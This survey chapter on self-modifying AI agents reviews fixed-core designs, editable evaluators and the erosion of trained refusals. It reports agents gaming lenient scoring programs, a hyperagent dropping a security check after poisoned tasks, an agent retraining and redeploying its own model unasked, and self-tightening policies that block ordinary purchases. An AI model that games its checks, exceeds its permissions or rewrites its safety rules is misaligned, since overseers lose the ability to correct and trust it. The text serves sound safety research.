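Eurisko could also modify its own control procedure, which decided what to work on next. Lenat reports that this always led to bugs. Today's language models are much better at editing such code, so designers can now let a system modify its own improvement procedure.

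### Hyperagents and editable evaluators

The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into an instruction for the next rewrite. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

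Hyperagents learned to keep notes on earlier attempts, track scores across versions and check for lopsided answers. One agent, which predicted whether conferences would accept research papers, answered "accept" 99% of the time and was right in only 49% of cases. After the hyperagent detected and corrected the bias, accuracy rose to 63%.

These improvements also carried over to new tasks. The researchers gave meta agents 50 iterations to build a grader for mathematical Olympiad solutions. The original meta agent made no progress in a typical run. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics raised accuracy from zero to 63%. The first grader scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of this gain came from learning to use that format.

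Safety rules are harder to preserve when a system can edit its own improvement procedure. In the marker experiment, the designers could at least give every version the same instruction to leave the markers alone. A hyperagent can rewrite the instructions that guide its successors, so such a rule can disappear. Harmful instructions can also become permanent, as when poisoned benchmark tasks led a hyperagent to skip a security check and pass that behavior on to its successors.

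Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the task data and the language model outside the editable code, partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. They point out that hiding the final test tasks prevents leaks but does not stop an agent from gaming the scores it trains on. In the main experiments they also fixed the rule for selecting parents.

A side experiment let the hyperagent edit that selection rule, starting from random selection. The average score on test tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection throughout and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. With five runs of each, none of the differences was statistically significant. Keeping the selection rule fixed therefore did not measurably lower scores, but the experiment did not test whether keeping the evaluator fixed would.

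A fixed evaluator can limit progress on tasks that have no direct benchmark, such as writing papers or proofs. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator evolve along with the agents it grades. They divide a run into epochs, and in each epoch one frozen evaluator grades the agents while challenger evaluators develop. At the end of the epoch, a challenger takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of labelled examples, such as proofs with human grades. The system then erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

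The labelled examples limit how much worse the evaluator can get at each replacement. If every measured score is within η of the evaluator's exact score on the full set, a replacement can lower the exact score by at most 2η.

Changing the evaluator can also correct its faults. Some of the system's paper reviewers were too lenient towards papers written by AI. The researchers collected AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and they rewarded later reviewers for rejecting those papers. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI work.

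This design keeps the labelled set and the scoring program fixed, so the guarantee covers only faults that the labelled examples reveal. If none of them contains an invented tool log, an evaluator that accepts every such log can still be adopted and kept.

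## A fixed core outside the system's reach

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its labelled examples and scoring program fixed while the rest of the system evolves. A robot's safety filter works only as long as the controller cannot edit it. Some designers have built whole systems around this separation, with a fixed core that the system cannot change and an outer part that it may rewrite.

### GOLEM

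An early design of this kind is GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel outlined in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) and presented in *GOLEM* (2014). The first title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps reminding it of its original goals.

Apart from a database of its own history, GOLEM has six parts:

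| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating program | Controls the system's actions | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely an operating program is to lead to each possible future | Yes |
| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Tester | Rates predictors by how well they would have predicted the recorded past | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the searcher to find new versions of the replaceable parts and installs the best | No |
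| Goal evaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it meets the goal | No, it is outside the system |

The metaprogram installs the operating program with the highest expected score. Suppose the purchasing agent scores 10 if it keeps the office stocked within budget and 0 otherwise. Its current program has an 80% chance of success, so its expected score is 8. A program with a 90% chance has an expected score of 9, so the metaprogram installs it. Another candidate has a 95% chance but would delete the metaprogram. The goal includes preserving the architecture, and the goal evaluator also takes the system's internal state into account. The evaluator therefore gives every future without the metaprogram a low score, and the metaprogram doesn't install that candidate.

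GOLEM does not need a proof for each rewrite. Goertzel considers the Gödel machine obviously infeasible and suggests that GOLEM could use ordinary heuristic search instead.

Goertzel calls a system "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. A fixed core also allows a weaker requirement, that the system either keep its goals or stop. For example, the metaprogram could shut everything down whenever the goal evaluator fails to respond. A purchasing agent that stops is useless but does little harm. This requirement would fit the 2014 article's goal of a system that is "probably beneficial" but "almost surely not destructive". It would be much less suitable for a program that lands aircraft.

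Goertzel conjectured that GOLEM would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, but did not prove it. The conjecture assumes that the goal evaluator works as intended and that nobody tampers with the hardware. If the goal evaluator is itself a GOLEM system, it needs its own evaluator, and the series has to end with an evaluator that isn't a GOLEM system, such as a person. Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not very hard under these restrictions, and that it was harder to update the goal as the world changes without losing its spirit.

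The replaceable predictor is another weak point. The tester checks predictors only against past events, so a predictor trained on small orders could pass and still badly mispredict the effects of a program that signs annual contracts. The metaprogram might then install a harmful program even though the goal evaluator would have scored the real outcome correctly.

By 2024 Goertzel doubted that unchangeable components or guardrails would work for AI at or above human level. The adaptable parts of such a system would often find ways around the fixed ones. The system could also ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AI systems to change the parts it could not change itself.

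### Can a rule inside the program be unconditional?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the core has to be outside the program. They conclude that if a program can rewrite all of its own code, no safety rule written in that code is unconditional.

The formal model assumes that a program can recover its complete source code and compute where each part begins and ends, and that at each stage it writes a complete successor, which then runs. To produce the successor, the program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, an evaluator judges the result, and a modifier writes the new code.

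The main theorem is that such a program can reach any source code in finitely many steps. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible strings in order, storing each one as data. Eventually the stored string is the desired program, and one last step outputs it. The program can even replace its modifier by storing the new version as data, handing control to it and then overwriting the old version.

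A $100 spending limit in a self-modifying program is source code, so some sequence of changes would remove it. The program's evaluator could veto those changes, but the program can rewrite the evaluator too. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang infer that only something the program cannot modify, such as hardware, a separate runtime or an institution, can enforce such a limit unconditionally.

The proof establishes less than this. The paper defines each program as producing its successor with its own evaluator and modifier. A program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged fits this definition but never changes. The proof avoids this problem by replacing the program's evaluator and modifier with chosen ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that a stricter evaluator limits the changes a system actually makes, but they still count all other code as reachable "in principle".

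Safety depends on the changes a system actually makes. Suppose the purchasing agent's checker is part of the agent's own program and rejects any rewrite that touches the payment function or the checker itself. If every code change must pass this checker, then by the induction argument, every later version keeps both parts intact. In Myreen's verified compiler, a real example, the code generator provably survived every change.

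Putting the checker outside the system still has a practical advantage. An internal checker is protected only by its own checks, so a single bug, corrupted byte or wrongly accepted edit can disable all later ones. An external checker can also let a bad version through, but it will still examine the next change, and people can restore the old version.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no evidence that current language models have the complete access to themselves that the theorem requires. However, many agents can already edit the program around the model, so they can change rules stored there whether or not the theorem applies. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recommend a human veto over self-modification, regular outside audits, and approval equipment that is physically and administratively separate from the system. Their claim that human and institutional oversight is the only natural boundary available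 at present is too strong, because separate software can also enforce a boundary.

### A single path to action

Soni's Antahkarana is an open software runtime for AI agents that learn and revise their own policies. A language model may propose any action but cannot carry one out. A component called the control ring receives the type of action and a score for how novel or risky it is, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft-block or hard-block. If the verdict is "allow", the ring issues a cryptographically signed token for that action. The programs that act on the outside world require a matching token that has not expired or been used before, so a token issued for $80 of toner cannot be used to buy an $800 chair.

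Soni tested this arrangement with 432 attacks meant to plant instructions for the model to follow, and none led to a real action.

The system can tighten its own policy automatically if the change passes a set of checks, but a person must always approve any loosening. The system writes its proposals in a restricted format that can express only changes to policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category. The format has no terms for the tests and verifier that check proposals, so a proposal cannot alter them. The runtime determines whether a proposal tightens or loosens the policy without relying on the proposer's description. It also compares the proposal's predicted effect on recorded cases with the measured effect, and discards the proposal if the two differ. In a demonstration, the system responded to near misses by lowering its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to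 0.59.

This rule can make a system too cautious. If the purchasing agent cuts its limit to $80 after one near miss and to $60 after another, it may be unable to buy printer cartridges until somebody intervenes. An attacker could cause this by staging near misses. The tests on recorded cases should catch some excessive tightening, but only if those cases resemble later ones. A needless refusal does little harm when an agent buys stationery, but it could be serious when an agent orders medicine.

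### Checking 291 states

Soni's central claim is that no action can bypass the control ring. To check it, Soni wrote a small model of how verdicts, tokens, actions and a supervisor's commands interact over time. A program starts from the model's initial state, follows every possible step and continues until it finds no new states. It found 291, and three properties held throughout:

- No action occurs without a valid, matching token issued in the same time step.
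- After a supervisor pauses or stops an agent, the agent takes no action in any later time step.
- Each token works only once.

Listing the reachable states avoids one of the main difficulties of the induction argument, which is having to strengthen the invariant by hand. The purchasing company had to do this with its spending rule before it could prove that every change preserved the rule. When the states are listed, the set of reachable states serves as the stronger invariant, because no step leads out of it and the program has checked every state in it.

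A faulty checker might approve everything it examines. Soni therefore includes deliberately broken models in the test suite, and a release fails unless the checker catches them. One model lets an action bypass the ring, and the checker finds a four-step route to a violation. The route takes eight steps in a model where an agent keeps acting after a supervisor has stopped it, and five in one where an agent can reuse a token. These are the shortest possible routes because the search tries shorter ones first. The tests rule out a checker that approves everything, but the checker may still miss kinds of fault that nobody planted.

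### From 122 tests to 563

Soni followed the runtime through six more releases, which added features such as long-term memory, teams of agents and a way for the system to improve its own abilities. The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, all of which passed at the latest release. Five of the releases added new invariants, with 37 more broken models for the checkers to catch. The sixth added three features but needed no new invariant. Soni takes this as a sign that the method can last, since developers would soon abandon one that required a new guarantee for every feature.

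The larger test suite adds little evidence for the original guarantee, because an exhaustive check of the same 291-state model always gives the same result, however much the surrounding software grows. But the model could stop matching the software. Soni tests for this by replaying records of activity through the model, which should reject any sequence that breaks its rules. The model accepted a million legal sequences and rejected a handmade bypass, but the legal sequences were synthetic. Monitors also watch the live system, though they only sample its events.

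Soni acknowledges most of these limits. The exhaustive result covers the coordination logic within a small model and excludes the learned component that scores risk. The claim that the guarantees survived growth is based on repeated tests, not on a proof about future releases. Every figure comes from Soni's own tests, and neither a planned outside attack challenge nor a months-long deployment trial was complete when the paper appeared. Soni is less careful in describing six action-safety invariants as machine-checked, since the paper reports the exhaustive result for only three.

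In one experiment that went beyond the small models, the system adopted a strategy it had proposed for itself, which raised a small language model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. The acceptance gate rejected a candidate that only made the model report more confidence, and another that made it less accurate. The safety checks and routing together added 0.021 milliseconds to requests that took about 270 milliseconds. This was a single run, so it shows that the gate can work but not how often it would fail.

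### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a fixed core of protected files, called the kernel. The kernel contains everything that could affect the agent's own grade, including the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the rules for accepting changes. The rest of the agent, called the genome, contains the prompts, tools, skills, accumulated advice and the instructions for the meta agent, a language model that proposes changes to the genome.

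Each proposed change has to meet several conditions:

- It may alter at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. The kernel rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel-owned file, before testing it.
- The system's score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of tasks, one of which is held out.
- The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
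- If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change until a person has reviewed it.

The last condition treats a very large gain as a possible sign of cheating. A similar rule might have flagged version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which reached a perfect score after two modifications. A system that cheats in smaller steps would avoid review. For example, three edits that each add 0.25 can raise a score from 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.03 allowance for noise also permits a slow decline, because ten changes that each lose 0.03 lower the score by 0.3.

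The gate has evaluated only one change that the system derived from its own experience, a set of four pieces of advice such as testing an idea for 60 seconds before committing the budget. The advice raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at a perfect 1.000, but it doubled the running cost, so the kernel rejected it. All the discoveries that Ganesan reports therefore came from the original genome. They show that a capable agent can do useful research under a locked kernel, but not that the kernel would keep the agent safe through hundreds of rewrites.

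### Harm within the rules

A fixed core can work as designed while the system does harm. In Soni's runtime, if the learned scorer underestimates an action's risk, the ring issues a valid token, so the action has permission and breaks none of the three properties. The running system also has far more states than the model, since just 40 independent on-off settings have about a trillion combinations. Soni plans to replace the enumeration with an inductive proof that works at any size, and to put statistical limits on the scorer's error rate. Those limits would hold only for inputs similar to those in the tests.

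Actions that are harmless one at a time can also do harm together. The purchasing agent may be allowed to read a supplier's confidential quote and to email other suppliers. If it reads one supplier's price and emails it to a competitor, each action may pass the ring. Soni's runtime has some defences against such combinations. It enforces budgets, tracks data from untrusted or sensitive sources, and has a supervisor that looks for small deviations shared by many agents. In tests, the supervisor traced these deviations to a common event without raising false alarms. But each defence looks for a kind of pattern that a designer chose in advance.

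A fixed core protects only the properties that someone thought to state. Soni's memory release, for example, added the rule that deleting a fact must also delete everything the system has derived from it. Under the original action rules alone, a summary of a deleted customer record could have stayed in memory without breaking any invariant. Soni's designers now write the tests for each new capability before building it. This makes them consider the risks early and prevents the system from choosing its own standard, but they can still overlook something.

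The gate also examines only the changes that a system proposes. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel points out that even if the gate checks deliberate changes perfectly, a system can lose its values through damage, forgetting or tampering. Goertzel proposes storing each value with the memories and connections from which the system could rebuild it, and running repairs between changes.

Suppose a number measures how far the system is from securely holding a value, and each round of changes and damage adds 1 to it. Without repair, it reaches 100 after 100 rounds, though no single round looks alarming. If repair removes 20% of the total after each round, the number never exceeds 5 before a repair or 4 after one, because (4 + 1) × 0.8 = 4. Goertzel's gate would compare damage with repair before each change and block the change if the system was still recovering from earlier damage. Goertzel had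 worked out the theory but not yet run the experiments. The proposal also needs some fixed protection, since an attacker could defeat the repair process by starving it of computing resources. Goertzel therefore wants to guarantee those resources so that the repair process doesn't have to compete for them within the system.

A core stays out of reach only while the barrier around it holds. In 2026, real AI test environments failed to contain their agents. Ganesan runs each agent in a fresh container that holds no kernel files or passwords and normally has no network access. Ganesan saw no escape attempts but did not search the logs systematically for them.

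The barrier also depends on people, because Soni's system needs a person's approval to loosen its policy. If a looser policy would help the system reach its goals, it would have a reason to persuade that person. The runtime records human decisions in the same tamper-evident log as the agents' actions, which makes a bad approval easier to trace but does not prevent it.

### The cost of freezing a mistake

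A system cannot repair an error in a core it cannot change. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of attempts, without needing to edit the kernel. One task was to build the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers. An agent cut the number of adjustable parameters from five to one in two and a half minutes by writing four of them into the code as constants. The unaltered scoring program gave the wrong answer until Ganesan corrected the counting rule.

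An AI agent can also put a mistake into the core. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, one agent chooses a research problem and writes the scoring program, which the kernel installs after several checks. In one run, the task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The best known design used 180. The agent entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so n comparisons scored

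(n − 175)/(186 − 175).

A weaker known design, with 186 comparisons, scored a perfect 1.0. The record design, with 180, scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

The system missed three chances to catch the error. The kernel confirmed that the scoring program gave the expected values for known cases, but did not check that better designs scored higher. The agent that audited the task read the range as its author had intended. The agent that wrote the final report noticed two conflicting scores but did not find the cause. The search never found a 179-comparison design, so the error did not affect the result. If it had found one, the system would have treated it as a step backwards and left it out of the report.

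Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task and caught it before any agent started work. Ganesan proposes checking that, among cases of known quality, the better ones receive higher scores. This check would prevent the error from recurring, but someone had to discover the error first.

Agents that cannot correct such errors can still help people find them. In two of the four cases of exploited scoring, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. In another task, two agents reported that the checking program they had received crashed because its author had left placeholders in it. But designers cannot count on a system to volunteer such reports when it gains by staying silent.

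Designers can also lock in fewer errors by freezing less of the system. Ganesan's kernel included the menu of search strategies given to agents. Under the cautious strategies, agents that started from a record solution tended to return it unchanged, and Ganesan had to replace the menu by hand for several kinds of problem. Ganesan now plans to let the meta agent propose new strategies through the gate, while the scoring programs stay locked.

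## Refusals stored in a model's weights

Ganesan's kernel protects files, and Soni's control ring protects the path from a decision to an action, but neither protects a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers create this tendency by rewarding the model for refusing such requests during training, until refusal becomes its likely answer. No line of code contains the rule. The tendency is spread over billions of weights that also hold everything else the model can do, so designers can't lock it without locking the whole model.

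### How harmless training weakens a refusal

Suppose the purchasing company trains its agent's model to refuse strangers' requests for gift cards, which are a common form of fraud. Later the agent trains itself to compare suppliers better. The new examples never mention gift cards, but the training changes many of the weights that the refusal depends on.

Let θ stand for all the weights and R(θ) for the log-odds of refusing, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of complying. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error L on the new task fastest. This gives Δθ = −η∇L, where η is a small step size and the gradient ∇L lists how quickly L changes with each weight. For a small step, the log-odds of refusing change by about

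∇R·Δθ = −η(∇R·∇L).

The change is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them that way. The refusal may get stronger or weaker, depending on the task.

A steady loss can be hard to notice at first. Suppose R starts at 4, where the model refuses 98% of the time, and each step lowers R by 0.05. The model still refuses 97% of the time after 10 steps, but the rate falls to 88% after 40 steps, 50% after 80, and 27% after 100.

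Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model, or training it further on new examples, can weaken its refusals even when the examples are harmless. They later found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, which helps explain why so little further training can undo it.

A checker cannot compare the refusal before and after a change the way it could compare the payment function, because retraining alters huge numbers of weights and nobody can tell from the weights which alterations affect the refusal. The checker can only test the model on sample requests, and its mistakes add up over many changes.

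### The agent that replaced its own model

An agent may retrain its model without being asked. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which described a system built on an open-weights model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and change. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented, and initially scored 0% on test queries.

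The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent could edit the application, run tests, use training tools, change the model's weights and deploy a new version. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the result, which then powered both the application and every future copy of the agent.

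Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, though they completed the whole update less reliably.

Retraining was a sensible repair for a model that lacked information about kelp, and the agent had the access it needed for each step. But nobody had decided that a routine bug fix should replace the agent. A company that reviewed only changes to the application's code would have missed the replacement.

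In a separate demonstration, Irregular showed that an agent could remove a model's learned refusal by retraining the model. Another retrained model learned sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the source. Both kinds of change reached every service and agent that used the shared model. The company recommends separate controls on whether an agent may modify a model and on who tests and approves the result.

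The researchers supplied the weights, the tools and the route to deployment, so the experiment shows what a capable agent may do with them, but not how often this happens in ordinary companies. Removing the training tools would make changing the weights harder but might not prevent it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that edits its own weights directly, without training.

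### Measuring the loss

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm without any attacker. They looked for it along four paths, in which an agent changes its model's weights, its memory, its tools or its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Three of their before-and-after comparisons were:

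| System | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Weights | Unsafe completion rate, 140 computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| SE-Agent | Memory | Refusal rate, 160 requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| AFlow | Workflow | Refusal rate, the same 160 requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |

SEAgent learns to use desktop software by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. It started from UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a model with seven billion weights. The 140 test cases came from a benchmark of 492 and included harmful user instructions and dangers in the environment, such as phishing websites. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives the increase of 15.8 percentage points a margin of error of about 12 points. Safety probably got worse, but how much is uncertain, and the agent was far from safe to begin with.

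Part of the increase may reflect greater skill. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that finishes more of what it starts will also finish more harmful tasks. But greater skill does not explain why, after self-training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing links it had previously avoided.

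Shao and colleagues also tested Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. All four Absolute-Zero models became less safe. In two further runs of 200 training steps, the researchers tested the models on 400 harmful requests after every ten steps and found that safety gradually declined. Some of these models started from base versions, which had not had the later training that developers usually use to teach refusals, so they are weaker evidence about trained refusals than AgentGen. AgentGen started from a 70-billion-weight Llama model that had received that training, and it also became less safe, as measured on 2,000 test cases.

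### Losing refusals with frozen weights

SE-Agent never changes its weights. It collected strategies from three rounds of work on 50 real software problems, and the researchers then added those strategies to its prompt. Afterwards it refused 87 of 160 requests for malicious code, down from 159. The invariant "the weights stay the same" held, but it was misspecified because the refusals depended on the prompt as well as the weights.

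In some cases the agent no longer refused but did not fully succeed in producing working malware. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, while the share of requests that Shao and colleagues counted as successful attacks rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

According to *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, harmless memories can push an agent towards acting when it should stop, because they record actions that worked. For example, instructions for lighting something may be harmless in one household task and dangerous in another.

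AFlow searches for better workflows. Over 20 rounds, it replaced a single attempt at each coding problem with three attempts and a step that chose among them. Accuracy on a set of ordinary problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. But the selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, and for a request to write malware, a working program is more detailed than a harmless imitation. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being a refusal, and the selection step picks a refusal only when all three are refusals, the system refuses 22% of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.216), even though no component has become less safe.

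An agent can also learn from its memories to please its users even when this harms someone else. Shao and colleagues gave seven models handwritten records of past successes and failures in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models never acted unsafely without the records, but did so in 71.8% of cases on average with them. In one case, a medical agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned high ratings before.

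The researchers wrote those records to be misleading, so 71.8% measures how easily bad memories influence an agent, not how often an agent acquires them. In another experiment, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Its safety was stable until about round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. The simulated customers never asked it to break a rule, and a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

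The results for tools are hard to interpret as a loss of safety. Eight models created tools and reused them in 25 test cases, and on average 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely. One typical tool unpacked archives in a way that would let a malicious archive overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Such failures may show only that the models write insecure code. When the researchers hid malicious code in public software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools, the best model refused in only 7.3% of 371 cases. The models may have had this serious weakness from the start.

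### Self-modification or ordinary fine-tuning?

Shao and colleagues compared self-play with ordinary fine-tuning for a single model. They collected every problem that an Absolute-Zero model had solved correctly during self-play, in which it sets and solves its own problems, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those solutions. The self-play model responded safely to 63.5% of harmful requests, and the fine-tuned copy to 52.25%. The data contained ordinary coding tasks and nothing explicitly harmful.

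Ordinary fine-tuning was therefore enough to cause the loss, and here it did more damage than self-play. The researchers suspect that the pressure to optimize for a task is responsible. That fits the gradient calculation, but one model and two training methods are not enough to establish it. They did not run the same comparison for SEAgent, so nobody knows how much of its rise to 55.3% fine-tuning on the same tasks would have caused.

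Self-modification still makes the problem harder to control. A developer who fine-tunes a model can inspect the examples, add safety data and test the result before release, but a self-improving agent may choose its own examples and start the next round of training before anyone has inspected them or tested the result.

Fine-tuning cannot explain safety losses in agents whose weights stayed fixed. *SEABench* compared such agents, which could revise their own instructions, memory and skills, with frozen copies that could not. In 3,435 attempts each, the self-modifying agents failed a safety test 1,105 times (32%) and the frozen copies 833 times (24%). *SEABench* also reports 316 failures in 720 tests for the self-modifying agents against none for the frozen copies, but it selected tests that the frozen copies had passed. The larger comparison is also biased towards showing a gap, because the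 search kept rewriting tasks to find ones where only the self-modifying agent failed. It is credible that self-modifying agents fail more often, but the gap may be smaller on tasks that were not selected this way.

### Attempts to make safety training last

Developers have tried to make refusals survive further training in three main ways. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues used tamper-resistant training, which practises against the loss in advance. The developer repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model and adjusts the starting weights so that the safeguard survives. In outline, the method looks for weights θ that make

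L_useful(θ) + λ·L_safe(θ + Δ)

as small as possible. L_useful measures errors on ordinary tasks, L_safe measures unsafe behaviour, Δ is the change caused by the simulated retraining, and λ sets how much safety counts. The method depends on how well the simulations match the training that later takes place. Later evaluations found that safeguards of this kind could fail when the real training differed even modestly from the simulated kind. An agent that designs its own training is likely to depart from what the developers simulated.

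Other methods limit the directions in which the weights may move. Before applying an update, the developer removes the part of it that would weaken refusals. In a small example with two adjustable weights, a and b, let

R = 4 − a − b².

At the start a = b = 0. Increasing a lowers R at once, so the method blocks it. A tiny change in b has almost no effect on R, so the method allows it. But if b then grows to 2, R falls to 0 and the model refuses only half the time. Recalculating the forbidden directions after each step would catch this, since R becomes sensitive to b as soon as b moves away from zero. This would take more computing and protect only the refusals the developer had thought to measure, so a model might keep refusing requests for gift cards but begin to help with fake invoices.

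The simplest method mixes safety examples into each round of training, so that losing a refusal counts as an error. Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that a few hundred examples could make a fine-tuned model much safer, but that too many made it refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. For a self-improving agent, someone also has to ensure that the examples stay in the training data. An agent that controls this data may drop the examples if they slow its progress on the task.

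Safety training seems to work less well when it is added after self-improvement. When Shao and colleagues trained an Absolute-Zero model on 1,000 safety examples after it had finished improving itself, its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still lower than before it began improving itself.

Newer methods generate safety training examples as the model changes. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a model plays both attacker and defender, and the training revisits past attempts that went badly. This resembles mixing in safety data, except that the examples follow the model's current weaknesses. However, an attacker that learns alongside the defender may share its blind spots. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which also trains models against each other, notes that balancing safety against usefulness during such training remains difficult.

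All three approaches make a loss less likely without proving that it cannot happen. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) still considers it an open question whether a self-improving loop can preserve a safety property.

### Where safety held or improved

A system can modify itself without becoming less safe. *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes a model's weights and the program around it together, with safety as an explicit aim. In tests on two models, it reduced compliance with harmful requests and made the agents harder to hijack through instructions hidden in their inputs, without broadly preventing them from doing harmless tasks. A competing method gave the smaller model a very low harm score but made it much less useful. The contrast with SEAgent, whose training rewarded only success at its tasks, suggests that the goal of the improvement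 process matters a great deal.

An agent can also remove unsafe skills from its library. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested a method that filters and retires skills. It cut the share of unsafe skills from 37.4% to 18.8%, and the rate at which agents retrieved unsafe skills in a new session fell from 35.3% to 8.7%. In one set of tests, it lowered the rate of harm by 17.3 percentage points but also lowered usefulness by 12.7 points. Some unsafe steps remained because they were part of otherwise useful skills.

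Simple instructions can restore some lost refusals. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. Its refusals rose from 87 to 107 of the 160 requests, and it solved as many software problems as before. Telling models to assess whether a project was safe before turning it into a tool raised the best refusal rate from about 7% to 69%. These models could evidently recognize many of the dangers but did not look for them unless told to.

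Some refusals also persisted despite misleading memories. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unsafely in all ten customer-service cases but in none of the ten financial ones. When a user asked for the best time to steal from a grandmother's retirement account, the model refused, although its records showed that risky investments had earned high ratings. GPT-5 made no unsafe choices in either sales or finance. Shao and colleagues suggest that obviously dangerous or illegal requests trigger safety training more strongly. If so, trained refusals may last longest in obvious cases and disappear sooner in ordinary ones, such as whether to grant a refund.

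The self-modifying agent sometimes did better than its frozen copy on SEABench. Only the frozen copy failed in 242 of the paired attempts, compared with 514 in which only the self-modifying agent failed. Some of those 242 are probably due to chance, since the same agent can act differently on the same task. Still, a self-modifying agent can learn caution from experience, and a rule that blocked every change would also prevent that learning.

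### What this means for written principles

Some developers write a document of principles and train a model to follow it. Like a frozen utility table, the document can stay the same while the model's tendency to follow it changes.

Putting the principles in the prompt makes them available to the model but doesn't determine how much weight it gives them. In SEABench, agents wrote themselves specific new rules containing words such as "always" or "all future", and these often took priority over a safety statement at the top of the agent's instructions. In another case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. The purchasing agent might likewise keep the sentence "never help with fraud" and add "always complete urgent gift-card orders without asking".

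If a company trains its agent never to retrain itself, that rule is a tendency stored in the same weights that retraining would change. The rule is easy to include and may well stop the agent from starting to retrain itself. But if any retraining does happen, by accident or on someone else's instructions, it may weaken the rule along with the agent's other trained tendencies.

Written principles are still useful as a standard for tests. The company can turn each principle into sample requests, keep those requests out of the agent's reach, and run them after every change to the weights, memory, tools or workflow. The tests need to run long enough to reveal delayed harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, an unsafe skill that an agent acquired early produced a measured harm rate of 40.7% on harmless tasks, compared with 19.8% for one acquired late. The two skills caused similar harm in the session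 after they were acquired, and the late one looked safer mainly because fewer tasks remained where it could cause harm.

For actions such as payments, the company can also enforce a limit outside the model. Harmful text, such as bad medical advice, is harder to block this way because it doesn't pass through a separate function that the company can restrict. A separate monitor can help. SEABench introduces one that reads an agent's reasoning before its answer goes out. In a test on one model, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changes to tools and skills, where a faulty tool can cause harm even when the reasoning that calls it looks harmless.
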